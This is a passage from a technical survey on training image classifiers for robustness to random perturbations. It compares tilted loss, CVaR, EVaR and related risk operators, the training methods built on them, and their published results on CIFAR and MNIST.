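Most of the change happens between $t=0.3$ and $t=0.5$ because of the spike, whose tilted loss is $\frac1t\log\big(1+p(e^{tH}-1)\big)$. Once $tH$ is well above $\log(1/p)$, this is roughly $H-\log(1/p)/t$. For $H=20$ and $p=0.001$, the spike starts to dominate at about $t=0.35$. At $t=1$ the tilted loss is well below 20, but its gradient is almost exactly that of the worst region.

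The effect of a given $t$ depends on the size of the losses. If training reduces every loss in the profile to a tenth of its value, the weights at $t=1$ become those in the row for $t=0.1$, and the worst region's share drops from nearly all of the weight to 0.7%. Training with a fixed $t$ can therefore start out close to adversarial training and end up close to noise augmentation.

In high dimensions, $t$ has to be very large for the tilted loss to get near the worst case. For a loss that is linear in the perturbation, with a maximum of 10 over a Euclidean ball in 3,072 dimensions, the tilted loss is about 1.6 at $t=100$ and reaches 5 only at about $t=500$.

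Wang, Gao and Xie (2024), in *Regularization for Adversarial Robust Learning*, study the term that the tilted loss adds to the clean loss as perturbations shrink. For uniform noise in a ball of radius $\epsilon$, they show that this term depends on the product $t\epsilon$. If $t\epsilon$ grows without bound as $\epsilon$ goes to zero, the term is $\epsilon$ times the norm of the loss gradient, as in adversarial training. If $t\epsilon$ goes to zero, the term is only $t\epsilon^2/2$ times the variance of the inner product between the loss gradient and a uniformly random point in the unit ball. For a Euclidean ball in $d$ dimensions, that variance is the squared gradient norm divided by $d+2$. These limits hold $d$ fixed, so a value of $t$ large enough to approximate adversarial training in three dimensions may be too small for images.

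### Tilting over examples or over perturbations

*Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization* (TERM, 2020) applies the formula to training examples, each with a single loss. The formula replaces the outer average, so a positive $t$ puts more weight on hard examples. *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* (Li, Beirami and colleagues, 2021) also uses negative $t$, which reduces the influence of outliers such as mislabelled data. Robustness to perturbations instead requires the tilt inside the average, $\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}[T_t(L)]$.

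Suppose one image has a loss of 4 on every perturbation, while another has a loss of 4 on 10% of perturbations and 0 on the rest. If we tilt over the two images' mean losses with $t=1$, the first image receives 97% of the gradient weight. If we tilt over perturbations within each image instead, each image keeps half the weight, but the bad 10% of the second image's perturbations receive 86% of that image's share. The outer tilt, over images, would give little weight to an image that is usually easy but occasionally fails badly.

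(Tilting can also cover disturbances of the network's own weights, the subject of *Tilted Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2024) and *Zeroth-Order Sharpness-Aware Learning with Exponential Tilting* (2025).)

### Overflow, bias and slow optimisation

At $t=100$, a loss of 1 requires computing $e^{100}$, which is too large for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Wang and colleagues mention such numerical errors as a drawback of strong tilting. The usual remedy is to subtract the largest sampled loss before exponentiating, so that no exponential exceeds 1, and add it back after taking the logarithm.

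Sampling error is harder to fix. The logarithm biases the estimate downwards, as the root does in a power mean. With 20 draws from the four-value profile, the sampled tilted loss at $t=1$ averages about 0.9, while the true value is 13.1. Estimating $\mathbb{E}[e^{tL}]$ to within 10% would take about 100,000 draws.

The sampled gradient is biased too, since it is a ratio of two averages. Li and colleagues reduce this bias in TERM by keeping a running estimate of the denominator across batches. One estimate is enough when tilting over a whole dataset, but tilting over perturbations would need one for each image. Each estimate would be out of date by the time its image came up again, because the network would have changed a great deal.

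Wang and colleagues use a multilevel Monte Carlo method instead. It picks a random level $\ell$ between 0 and $\ell_{\max}$, with each level half as likely as the one below it, and draws $2^\ell$ perturbations. It computes the gradient from all of them, subtracts the average of the gradients from the two halves (except at level 0), and divides by the probability of picking that level. The corrections add up across levels, so the expected result equals the expected gradient from $2^{\ell_{\max}}$ draws. With $\ell_{\max}=10$, this reduces the bias as much as 1,024 draws would, but takes only about 5.5 draws on average. It still can't find a region that 1,024 random draws would miss. The convergence guarantee for non-convex losses also assumes a bounded loss, and cross-entropy is unbounded.

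A finite $t$ makes the objective smooth. In the example with losses of $3\theta$, $3(1-\theta)$ and 0, the maximum has a kink at $\theta=\tfrac12$, while the tilted loss is a smooth convex curve with its minimum at the same point. Li and colleagues show that the maximum curvature of the tilted loss eventually grows in proportion to $t$, so gradient descent needs smaller steps. Their error bound for the stochastic version grows much faster, as $e^{2t(L_{\max}-L_{\min})}$. For losses between 0 and 20 and $t=1$, that factor is about $10^{17}$. But this is only an upper bound, and they report that TERM took at most two to three times as long as ordinary training in their applications.

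### Drawing from the tilted distribution

Sampling would be more efficient if the draws already favoured high losses. An equivalent form of the tilted loss describes the ideal distribution to draw from:

$$T_t(L)=\max_p\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim p}[L(\delta)]-\frac1t\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\mathfrak r)\Big\}.$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\mathfrak r)=\mathbb{E}_p[\log(p/\mathfrak r)]$, measures how far the distribution $p$ is from the original noise $\mathfrak r$. The best $p$ has density proportional to $\mathfrak r(\delta)\,e^{tL(\delta)}$. Taking a plain average of loss gradients over draws from this distribution gives the gradient of the tilted loss.

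Dong, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning*, arrived at nearly the same objective from adversarial training. They worried that a single attack algorithm explores too little of the perturbation box, so they train on a distribution of adversarial perturbations for each image. Without further restrictions, the worst distribution would put all its probability on the single worst perturbation. They prevent this by maximising

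$$\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim p}[L(\delta)]+\lambda\,\mathcal H(p),$$

where the entropy $\mathcal H(p)=-\mathbb{E}_p[\log p]$ is higher for more spread-out distributions. Under uniform noise, the KL divergence is a constant minus the entropy. If $p$ could be any distribution on the box, the maximum would therefore be the tilted loss at $t=1/\lambda$ plus a constant that does not depend on the classifier. Their setting of $\lambda=0.01$ corresponds to $t=100$.

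In practice, $p$ is restricted to simpler families. The basic version draws each pixel's disturbance from its own Gaussian, applies a tanh function to keep it in the box, and adjusts the means and standard deviations by gradient ascent. With seven steps of five draws each, it takes about five times as long as seven-step PGD. Two faster versions train a second network to produce the distribution from the image. One outputs the Gaussian parameters, and the other turns random numbers directly into perturbations.

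The table shows accuracy on clean images and under attack, where an image counts only if the classifier withstands every attack tested:

| Training method | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 attacked | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.8% | 0.0% | 78.6% | 0.0% |
| PGD | 86.9% | 48.3% | 61.5% | 24.5% |
| Gaussian for each image | 86.9% | 50.6% | 62.7% | 27.1% |
| Gaussian from a network | 87.8% | 50.0% | 62.8% | 26.9% |
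| Perturbations from a network | 88.0% | 49.8% | 64.1% | 26.8% |

The gain of about two percentage points on CIFAR-10 shrank against a better baseline, a PGD-trained model with early stopping and well-chosen weight decay. When Dong and colleagues used the same settings for the basic version, its accuracy under 100-step PGD was 55.0%, compared with 54.2% for the baseline. Increasing $\lambda$ from zero generally improved robustness until $\lambda$ became too large. Moving slightly away from the worst case can thus help even against worst-case attacks, perhaps because varied perturbations prevent the model from adapting to one attack.

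In *Adversarially Robust Learning via Entropic Regularization*, Jagatap, Joshi and colleagues (2020) likewise train on samples from a distribution that favours high-loss points close to each image. They report robust accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10 that matches or exceeds that of several leading methods of the time.

A more recent version draws from the tilted density without restricting its shape. Wang (2025), in *Iterative Sampling Methods for Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization*, builds on *Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2021), whose objective includes a tilted loss over random perturbations of each example. In Wang's version the noise is Gaussian with variance $v$, and the tilt is $t=1/(\lambda v)$ for a penalty $\lambda$ on distance. His sampler repeats a Langevin step,

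$$z\leftarrow z+\tau\Big(\frac{\nabla_zL(z)}{\lambda}-(z-x)\Big)+\sqrt{2\tau v}\;\zeta,$$

where $z$ is the perturbed image, $L(z)$ its loss, $\tau$ the step size and $\zeta$ fresh standard normal noise. The step moves uphill on the loss, pulls the image back towards the original $x$ and adds noise. With $v=0$ it becomes an ordinary gradient search for the worst perturbation, minus a penalty for distance.

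On MNIST, this method was more accurate than the noiseless search at every attack strength. On CIFAR-10, it also did better with $v=0.01$, but with $v=1$ its clean accuracy fell to 10%, no better than guessing. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, noise with a variance of 1 obscures the image, so the drop is probably due more to the noise distribution than to the tilt.

### Choosing the tilt through a tail fraction

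All these methods leave the user to choose $t$ or $\lambda$, neither of which is a share of perturbations. Entropic value at risk (EVaR) replaces them with the tail fraction $\rho$. It comes from the Chernoff bound, which applies Markov's inequality to $e^{tL}$:

$$\mathbb{P}[L\ge u]\le e^{-tu}\,\mathbb{E}\big[e^{tL}\big].$$

If we set the right-hand side equal to $\rho$ and solve for $u$, we get a number that the loss exceeds with probability at most $\rho$. It is therefore an upper bound on the quantile loss. Every positive $t$ gives such a bound, and EVaR is the lowest:

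$$\mathrm{EVaR}_\rho(L)=\inf_{t>0}\frac1t\Big(\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{tL}\big]+\log\frac1\rho\Big).$$

For the four-value profile at $\rho=0.01$, the expression is 16.7 at $t=0.3$, 15.5 at $t=0.5$ and 17.7 at $t=1$. Its minimum is 15.0, near $t=0.41$.

EVaR is never below CVaR. Since the exponential is convex, $e^{t\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\rho}$ is at most the mean of $e^{tL}$ over the worst share $\rho$, which in turn is at most $\mathbb{E}[e^{tL}]/\rho$. Taking logarithms and dividing by $t$ gives the result. The profile shows how large the gaps can be:

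| Tail fraction $\rho$ | Quantile loss | CVaR | EVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 6.5 | 15.0 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 2.1 | 10.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.55 | 8.8 |

For normally distributed losses, EVaR, CVaR and the quantile are close. At $\rho=0.01$, they are the mean plus 3.03, 2.67 and 2.33 standard deviations. They can differ much more under the 0-1 loss. At the same $\rho$, an image with an error rate of 0.5% has an EVaR of 0.92, a CVaR of 0.5 and a quantile loss of 0, so EVaR would be much too strict for someone willing to ignore 1% of perturbations.

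Li and colleagues propose a closer bound, tilted value at risk, based on a stronger version of the Chernoff bound for non-negative losses. If zero is the lowest possible loss, tilted value at risk is 12.3 for the profile at $\rho=0.01$, which is lower than EVaR but still almost twice the CVaR.

EVaR gives a looser bound, but it adapts the tilt $t$ to the losses. If every loss doubles, the best $t$ halves and EVaR doubles, so a uniform drop in the losses during training does not by itself weaken the emphasis on the tail. The expression is convex in $1/t$, though not in $t$, so a simple one-dimensional search finds the minimum.

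EVaR also gives every sampled loss some gradient weight, whereas CVaR uses only the draws above its threshold. This advantage disappears when $\rho$ times the number of draws is at most 1, because sampled CVaR then equals the highest loss drawn, and so does sampled EVaR, which lies between CVaR and the highest loss. At $\rho=0.01$, EVaR trains only on the worst draw unless there are more than 100 draws.

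### PRASS: training with EVaR

In 2024, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, in *PRASS*, combined EVaR with a search over perturbation distributions. (This is a different group from Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir.) Their objective is

$$\min_h\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\sup_{p\in\mathcal P}\mathrm{EVaR}_\rho\big(L(\delta);\,\delta\sim p\big)\Big],$$

where $\mathcal P$ is a set of distributions on the perturbation box, in practice Gaussians. The training method works as follows:

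1. Draw perturbations from the current Gaussian and compute their losses.
2. Weight each draw by a non-decreasing function of $e^{tL}$.
3. Move the Gaussian's parameters towards those that the weighted draws suggest, and repeat for a fixed number of steps.
4. Estimate EVaR under the resulting Gaussian and update the network.

The search needs only loss values, not gradients with respect to the image, so it would also work for disturbances that are not differentiable.

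The PRASS objective lacks the entropy term that Dong and colleagues added. If the Gaussian may shrink to a point, the worst distribution puts all its probability on the worst perturbation. The loss is then constant, so its EVaR equals the loss at that perturbation. Solving PRASS exactly would then be equivalent to adversarial training. PRASS's low accuracy under attack shows that the search stays far from that solution.

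Zhang and colleagues tested small convolutional networks on MNIST and 18-layer residual networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with $\epsilon=8/255$ for the colour images. They estimated ProbAcc from 200 random perturbations per image. The baselines included TRADES, a form of adversarial training that balances robustness against clean accuracy, as well as TERM and the CVaR method of Robey and colleagues. The main results for colour images were:

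| Training method | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 under PGD | CIFAR-10 ProbAcc(0.05) | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 ProbAcc(0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 91.6% | 0.0% | 82.3% | 65.5% | 45.3% |
| PGD | 80.3% | 44.5% | 79.0% | 51.8% | 50.1% |
| TRADES | 74.8% | 45.6% | 73.2% | 48.9% | 47.4% |
| CVaR, $\rho=0.1$ | 90.0% | 0.0% | 82.1% | 67.1% | 59.8% |
| PRASS, $\rho=0.01$ | 92.0% | 5.1% | 89.1% | 69.5% | 63.0% |
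| PRASS, $\rho=0.1$ | 92.2% | 4.3% | 88.5% | 70.1% | 63.4% |

PRASS had the highest clean accuracy and ProbAcc on both datasets. The differences on MNIST were small, where ProbAcc(0.05) was 98.8% for PRASS at $\rho=0.1$ and 97.3% for standard training. A stricter test, which certifies ProbAcc(0.05) with very high confidence, gave 87.9% on CIFAR-10 for PRASS at $\rho=0.01$, 79.3% for CVaR training at $\rho=0.1$ and 76.8% for standard training.

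The improvement is hard to attribute to EVaR because PRASS differs from the CVaR baseline in both its aggregation operator and its perturbation distribution, and the table does not isolate the effect of either. The published formulas are also inconsistent about the tail fraction, dividing by $\rho$ in some places and by $1-\rho$ in others. For the four-value profile at $\rho=0.01$, dividing by $\rho$ gives 15.0, while dividing by $1-\rho$ gives 0.40, which is close to the mean. Some of the reported figures also cannot be right. On MNIST, ProbAcc for PRASS at $\rho=0.01$ falls from 98.95% to 98.23% as the tolerance rises from 0.05 to 0.1, although a looser tolerance can never lower ProbAcc.

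Zhang and colleagues also conclude that adversarial training does not improve probabilistic robustness, but their CIFAR-100 results suggest otherwise. PGD training raised ProbAcc(0.05) there from 45.3% to 50.1%, despite much lower clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, PGD training had a lower ProbAcc than standard training, but its ProbAcc was only 1.3 percentage points below its clean accuracy, compared with 9.2 points for standard training. This agrees with *PRBench* and suggests that PGD training's weak scores here come mainly from errors on clean images.

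## How each operator redistributes weight over perturbations

PRASS searches for a harmful perturbation distribution and then applies EVaR to it, although EVaR already includes a search of this kind. EVaR, CVaR, and the essential supremum each equal the highest mean loss over a set of reweighted versions of the original noise, and they differ only in how much reweighting they allow.

### Worst-case means

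A reweighting is a function $Z(\delta)$ that is never negative and has mean 1 under the perturbation distribution $\mathfrak r$. Where $Z=3$, perturbations become three times as likely, and where $Z=0$ they drop out. The mean loss under the new distribution is $\mathbb{E}[ZL]$, so the operators take the form

$$\mathcal A(L)=\sup_{Z\in\mathcal Z}\ \mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim\mathfrak r}\big[Z(\delta)L(\delta)\big].$$

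Pichler and Schlotter (2018), in *Entropy Based Risk Measures*, give the set $\mathcal Z$ for each operator. The table shows these limits, along with the share of probability that each loss in the four-value profile receives under the worst reweighting at $\rho=0.01$:

| Operator | Limit on $Z$ | Loss 0.1 | Loss 1 | Loss 5 | Loss 20 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | $Z=1$ | 90% | 9% | 0.9% | 0.1% | 0.245 |
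| CVaR | $Z\le1/\rho$ | 0% | 0% | 90% | 10% | 6.5 |
| EVaR | $\mathbb{E}[Z\log Z]\le\log(1/\rho)$ | 20.9% | 3.0% | 1.5% | 74.6% | 15.0 |
| Essential supremum | none | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 20 |

The quantity $\mathbb{E}[Z\log Z]$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new distribution from the original one. It limits the total reweighting but not the weight of any single perturbation. EVaR can therefore make the worst region 746 times as likely, compared with at most 100 times under CVaR.

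Zhang and colleagues prefer EVaR partly because it takes the whole loss distribution into account, not just the tail. In this example, the ordinary perturbations keep a fifth of the weight, but three quarters of the weight goes to the worst 0.1%, so the most extreme losses dominate EVaR far more than they dominate CVaR.

### Deriving the CVaR case

The proof for CVaR has two halves. Take any $Z$ with $0\le Z\le1/\rho$ and mean 1, and any threshold $\alpha$. Since $Z$ has mean 1, we can take $\alpha$ out of the expectation:

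$$\mathbb{E}[ZL]=\alpha+\mathbb{E}[Z(L-\alpha)]\le\alpha+\mathbb{E}[Z(L-\alpha)_+]\le\alpha+\frac1\rho\,\mathbb{E}[(L-\alpha)_+].$$

The first inequality drops the negative values of $L-\alpha$, and the second uses the cap on $Z$. The right-hand side is the expression that Rockafellar and Uryasev minimise over $\alpha$, so no permitted reweighting gives a mean loss above CVaR.

It remains to find a reweighting that reaches CVaR. Let $q_\rho$ be the quantile loss, and set

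$$Z^*=\begin{cases}1/\rho & \text{where } L>q_\rho,\\ c & \text{where } L=q_\rho,\\ 0 & \text{where } L<q_\rho,\end{cases}\qquad c=\frac{\rho-\mathbb{P}[L>q_\rho]}{\rho\,\mathbb{P}[L=q_\rho]}.$$

We don't need $c$ if no block of perturbations has a loss of exactly $q_\rho$. By the definition of the quantile, at most a share $\rho$ of the losses lie above $q_\rho$ and at least a share $\rho$ lie at or above it. So $c$ lies between 0 and $1/\rho$, and $Z^*$ satisfies the cap. Its mean is 1, and $\mathbb{E}[Z^*L]$ equals the earlier formula for CVaR with a split block.

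In the profile at $\rho=0.05$, for example, perturbations with a loss of 20 or 5 become 20 times as likely, and those with a loss of 1 about 8.9 times as likely.

### EVaR and the operators between it and CVaR

For EVaR we can start from the tilted loss, which is the maximum of $\mathbb{E}[ZL]-\frac1t\mathbb{E}[Z\log Z]$ over all reweightings. If the divergence is at most $\log(1/\rho)$, then for every $t>0$

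$$\mathbb{E}[ZL]\le T_t(L)+\frac1t\log\frac1\rho.$$

EVaR is the lowest value of the right-hand side over $t$. Weights proportional to $e^{tL}$ attain this value when $t$ makes them use the whole divergence budget. If the budget is large enough to move all the probability onto the highest loss, EVaR equals the essential supremum.

*Entropic Value-at-Risk* (Ahmadi-Javid, 2012) introduced this operator and its link to the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The original result covered bounded losses, which exclude cross-entropy. The *Addendum to: Entropic Value-at-Risk* (2012) extended it to every loss for which $\mathbb{E}[e^{tL}]$ is finite at all $t$, including cross-entropy under Gaussian noise if the network's output scores grow at most linearly with the perturbation.

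CVaR never exceeds EVaR because any reweighting that respects the cap of $1/\rho$ is also within the divergence budget.

Pichler and Schlotter fill the gap between the two with a family that uses other measures of divergence, called Rényi entropies. For $q\ge1$ its members are

$$\inf_{\alpha}\Big\{\alpha+\rho^{-1/q}\,\big\|(L-\alpha)_+\big\|_q\Big\}.$$

This family equals CVaR at $q=1$ and approaches EVaR as $q$ grows. At $q=2$ the weights must satisfy $\mathbb{E}[Z^2]\le1/\rho$, and the profile's value at $\rho=0.01$ is 8.1. Setting $\alpha=0$ instead of minimising over $\alpha$ gives 8.5, the power-mean bound on CVaR given earlier. Unlike a plain power mean, this family has a tail fraction as a parameter, which makes it easier to interpret.

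### A price instead of a limit

The tilted loss allows any reweighting but subtracts a penalty of $1/t$ per unit of divergence. *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination* (Föllmer and Weber, 2015) describes a class of operators of this form, in which a penalty determines how seriously to take each alternative distribution. A hard limit on reweighting is the special case where the penalty is either zero or infinite.

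Because the penalty per unit of divergence is fixed, the effect of a given $t$ depends on the size of the losses. At $t=1$, the worst reweighting of the four-value profile has a divergence of 6.9, but this falls to 0.01 if every loss is a tenth as large. EVaR at $\rho=0.01$ uses a divergence of 4.6 in both cases.

### Protection against the wrong noise distribution

A low CVaR under one perturbation distribution also limits the mean loss under others. Suppose we train with uniform noise between $-1$ and $1$, but the real noise has the triangular density from the first section, which peaks at zero. That density is never more than twice the uniform density, so the mean loss under triangular noise is at most the CVaR at $\rho=\tfrac12$ under uniform noise.

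This guarantee weakens quickly as the number of input dimensions grows. If the same change affects $k$ independent pixels, the ratio of the densities reaches $2^k$. At $\rho=0.01$, the CVaR cap of 100 covers six pixels. For EVaR, each pixel uses $\ln2-\tfrac12\approx0.19$ of the budget, so the total of 4.6 covers 23 pixels. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so at a practical $\rho$ neither operator comes close to covering a modest error in the assumed noise of every pixel. The model might still do well under the real noise, but a low CVaR or EVaR does not guarantee it.

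### The axioms of coherence

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a measure of financial risk should have. For losses over perturbations they are:

- **Monotonicity:** if $L_1\le L_2$ on every perturbation, then $\mathcal A(L_1)\le\mathcal A(L_2)$. A model that does at least as well everywhere has no higher risk.
- **Translation equivariance:** $\mathcal A(L+c)=\mathcal A(L)+c$. Adding a constant to every loss adds the same constant to the risk.
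- **Positive homogeneity:** $\mathcal A(\lambda L)=\lambda\mathcal A(L)$ for $\lambda>0$. Changing the unit of loss changes only the unit of risk.
- **Subadditivity:** $\mathcal A(L_1+L_2)\le\mathcal A(L_1)+\mathcal A(L_2)$. Combining two losses creates no extra risk.

Any worst-case mean has all four coherence properties. A single weighted mean with non-negative weights that average 1 is monotone, shifts and scales with the losses, and is additive. Taking the highest of many such means preserves the first three properties but weakens additivity to subadditivity, because the worst weights for $L_1$ need not be the worst for $L_2$. The mean, CVaR, EVaR and the essential supremum are therefore coherent, and so is the plain supremum. Conversely, under mild technical conditions, every coherent operator is a worst-case mean over some set of distributions.

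Power means with $q>1$ are not translation equivariant. Adding 1 to every loss in the four-value profile raises the power mean at $q=2$ by only 0.64, from 0.85 to 1.49. This could matter in training with label smoothing, which gives even a perfect prediction a positive loss. The ratios between losses move closer to 1, so a power mean with the same $q$ puts less emphasis on the tail.

The tilted loss is neither positively homogeneous nor subadditive. At $t=0.5$, doubling every loss in the profile raises its value from 6.3 to 26.2, more than four times as high. Measuring cross-entropy in bits instead of natural units multiplies every loss by 1.44, which also changes the objective unless $t$ changes as well. Föllmer and Weber don't regard the lack of homogeneity as a defect in finance, where a position acceptable at one size may be unacceptable at a thousand times that size. Homogeneity seems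 more useful for a training loss, because its unit is arbitrary.

### Why the quantile is not subadditive

The quantile loss satisfies every axiom except subadditivity. Suppose a network has two outputs, one that identifies a road sign and one that locates it. Each output has a loss of 5 on 0.8% of perturbations and 0 otherwise, and the two never fail on the same perturbation. At $\rho=0.01$, each output's quantile loss is 0. But the total loss is 5 on 1.6% of perturbations, so its quantile loss is 5, which is more than $0+0$. CVaR is 4 for each output and 5 for the total, which is less than $4+4$.

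Checking each part of a system separately at a 1% tolerance doesn't show that the whole system meets that tolerance. If a hundred outputs each fail on a different 1% of perturbations, each output's quantile loss is zero, but every perturbation makes one of them fail. Quantile tolerances do add, however. If each of two outputs stays within its bound on 99% of perturbations, their total stays within the sum of the bounds on at least 98%.

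The same failure causes the peak that made the quantile hard to minimise. In the example with losses of $3\theta$, $3(1-\theta)$ and 0, the losses at $\theta=\tfrac12$ are the average of those at $\theta=0$ and $\theta=1$. The quantile loss at $\rho=\tfrac13$ is 0 at both ends, so a subadditive and homogeneous operator would be at most 0 at $\theta=\tfrac12$, but the quantile loss there is 1.5.

The problem disappears when the losses are jointly normal and $\rho\le\tfrac12$, since the quantile is then the mean plus a non-negative multiple of the standard deviation, as Föllmer and Weber note. Losses that are nearly linear in Gaussian noise come close to this case, but losses with rare, separate regions of failure, like those in the road-sign example, do not.

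### One curve for each operator under the 0-1 loss

Under the 0-1 loss, every operator except the plain supremum depends only on the probability $p$ that a perturbation causes an error. Each one therefore reduces to a curve $\Psi(p)$, and the risk is the average of $\Psi(p)$ over examples. Bungert and colleagues use such curves to define a general class of robust objectives for two-class problems. The table gives the curves and some values for $\rho=0.01$, $q=10$ and $t=10$:

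| Operator | $\Psi(p)$ | $p=0.1\%$ | $p=0.5\%$ | $p=2\%$ | $p=60\%$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | $p$ | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| Quantile | 1 if $p>\rho$, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| CVaR | $\min(p/\rho,1)$ | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| EVaR | highest error rate within the divergence budget | 0.75 | 0.92 | 1 | 1 |
| Power mean | $p^{1/q}$ | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.95 |
| Tilted loss | $\frac1t\log\big(1+p(e^t-1)\big)$ | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.95 |
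| Essential supremum | 1 if $p>0$, otherwise 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The CVaR curve follows from the reweighting form. The region of errors has probability $p$, and CVaR can multiply this probability by at most $1/\rho$, up to a total of 1. Bungert and colleagues derive the same curve from the minimisation formula and point out that the curve is the smallest concave function that never falls below the quantile's step.

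The step does not reward reducing an error rate from 0.5% to 0.1% or from 60% to 30%, and CVaR rewards only improvements below $\rho$. A concave curve that rises all the way from 0 to 1 rewards both reductions. At $q=10$, the power mean falls by 0.09 in the first case and 0.06 in the second. The essential supremum is a step at zero, so it rewards only removing the last errors.

Concavity also affects how a model should distribute its errors among images. Suppose we can choose between two images with error rates of 0.9% each, or one with 1.8% and one with 0%. The mean is the same either way. At $\rho=0.01$ the average quantile loss is 0 for the even split and ½ for the uneven one, so the quantile favours the even split. CVaR favours the uneven one, with an average of 0.5 against 0.9. A concave curve is steepest near zero, so it pays to make one image fully robust at the expense of another.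 If the requirement really is that each image pass at a 1% tolerance, CVaR training can therefore push in the wrong direction. (Concavity has a theoretical advantage as well, since the existence proofs in the next section depend on it.)

### From a curve back to an operator

A curve for the 0-1 loss can be extended to other losses. For each level $u$, "the loss exceeds $u$" is an event with some probability, to which we can apply the curve. For non-negative losses, adding up the results over all levels gives

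$$\mathcal A_\Psi(L)=\int_0^\infty\Psi\big(\mathbb{P}[L>u]\big)\,du.$$

The identity curve gives the mean, a step curve gives the quantile loss, and $\min(p/\rho,1)$ gives CVaR. Föllmer and Weber show that every increasing concave curve from 0 to 1 gives a coherent operator, which is a weighted average of CVaRs with different tail fractions.

However, different operators can share a curve. The power mean at $q=2$ has the curve $\sqrt p$, but putting $\sqrt p$ into the integral gives a different operator, which is coherent. For the four-value profile, this operator gives 1.26 and the power mean gives 0.85. Results about 0-1 curves therefore don't necessarily hold for training with cross-entropy.

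One of Föllmer and Weber's examples, the curve $1-(1-p)^n$, gives the expected highest loss among $n$ independent draws, and it describes what happens when we train with too few samples. Sampled CVaR with 20 draws and $\rho\le0.05$ is exactly the highest of the 20 losses, so someone who sets $\rho=0.01$ but draws only 20 perturbations is minimising the operator with the curve $1-(1-p)^{20}$. That operator is coherent, but much milder than intended. At an error rate of 1% it gives 0.18, while the true CVaR gives 1.

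### The operators side by side

The last table lists the operators' values on the two worked cases. In the numerical spike column, the loss is 20 with probability 0.001 and 0 otherwise, which is the four-value profile with its three lower losses set to 0. This change hardly affects EVaR, the power mean at $q=10$ or the tilted loss at $t=1$, because the worst 0.1% of perturbations almost completely determine all three. CVaR falls from 6.5 to 2, since most of the worst 1% had a loss of 5.

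| Operator | Four-value profile | Spike with $H=20$, $p=0.001$ | Any spike with $p>0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.245 | 0.02 | $pH$ |
| Quantile, $\rho=0.01$ | 1 | 0 | $H$ if $p>\rho$, otherwise 0 |
| CVaR, $\rho=0.01$ | 6.5 | 2 | $\min(p/\rho,1)\,H$ |
| Power mean, $q=10$ | 10.0 | 10.0 | $p^{1/q}H$ |
| Tilted loss, $t=1$ | 13.1 | 13.1 | $\frac1t\log\big(1+p(e^{tH}-1)\big)$ |
| EVaR, $\rho=0.01$ | 15.0 | 15.0 | $H$ if $p\ge\rho$, otherwise between CVaR and $H$ |
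| Essential supremum | 20 | 20 | $H$ |
| Supremum | 20 | 20 | $H$ (also when $p=0$, if the region is nonempty) |

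## What the objectives do to decision boundaries

Under continuous noise, the loss on the clean input doesn't affect any operator in the last table except the supremum, since a single point has probability zero. Bungert and colleagues show that a classifier can therefore misclassify a training example and still have zero loss.

### A mislabelled point with zero loss

Their example has two data points, one with label 0 and one with label 1, far enough apart that a simple boundary can run between their perturbation balls. A second classifier adds a thin spike to this boundary that extends the region of label 1 over the point with label 0, so it mislabels that point. But if the spike fills at most a share $\rho$ of that point's perturbation ball, the quantile loss is still zero. Both classifiers then have the lowest possible risk, so the objective does not favor the sensible one.

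In high dimensions, the mislabelled region can be thick. A ball of radius $r\epsilon$ fills a share $r^d$ of the ball of radius $\epsilon$. For $d=3{,}072$ and $r=0.9985$, that share is 1%, so at $\rho=0.01$ a classifier could mislabel an image and every perturbation up to 99.85% of the permitted length, and the image would still pass.

CVaR penalises this example, since its value is 1 when 1% of perturbations fail. But if the mislabelled ball has half the permitted radius, a random perturbation falls inside it with probability about $10^{-925}$, and CVaR is practically zero. The essential supremum misses the error only if the classifier mislabels the clean image but labels a random perturbation of it correctly with probability 1.

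### A repair that penalises the boundary

Bungert and colleagues replace the aggregated loss with the larger of the clean loss and the aggregated loss:

$$\min_h\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max\Big\{\ell(h(x),y),\;\mathcal{A}_{\delta\sim\mathfrak r}\,\ell(h(x+\delta),y)\Big\}\Big].$$

If the two points in the example are equally common, the classifier with the spike now has a risk of ½, while the one without it still has a risk of zero. CVaR takes the highest mean loss over a set of distributions, and the repair adds the distribution that puts all its probability on the clean input to that set. The repaired operator is therefore still coherent.

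For two classes and the 0-1 loss, the repair also has a geometric meaning. Let $\Psi(p)$ be the operator's curve from the last section, which turns an error probability $p$ into a value between 0 and 1. If the classifier gets the clean input wrong, the maximum is 1. If it gets the clean input right, the maximum is $\Psi(p)$. Averaging over examples gives the standard risk, which is the error rate on clean inputs, plus a penalty:

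$$\operatorname{Per}_\Psi(S)=\int_{S^c}\Psi\big(\mathbb{P}[x+\delta\in S]\big)\,d\mu_0(x)+\int_{S}\Psi\big(\mathbb{P}[x+\delta\notin S]\big)\,d\mu_1(x).$$

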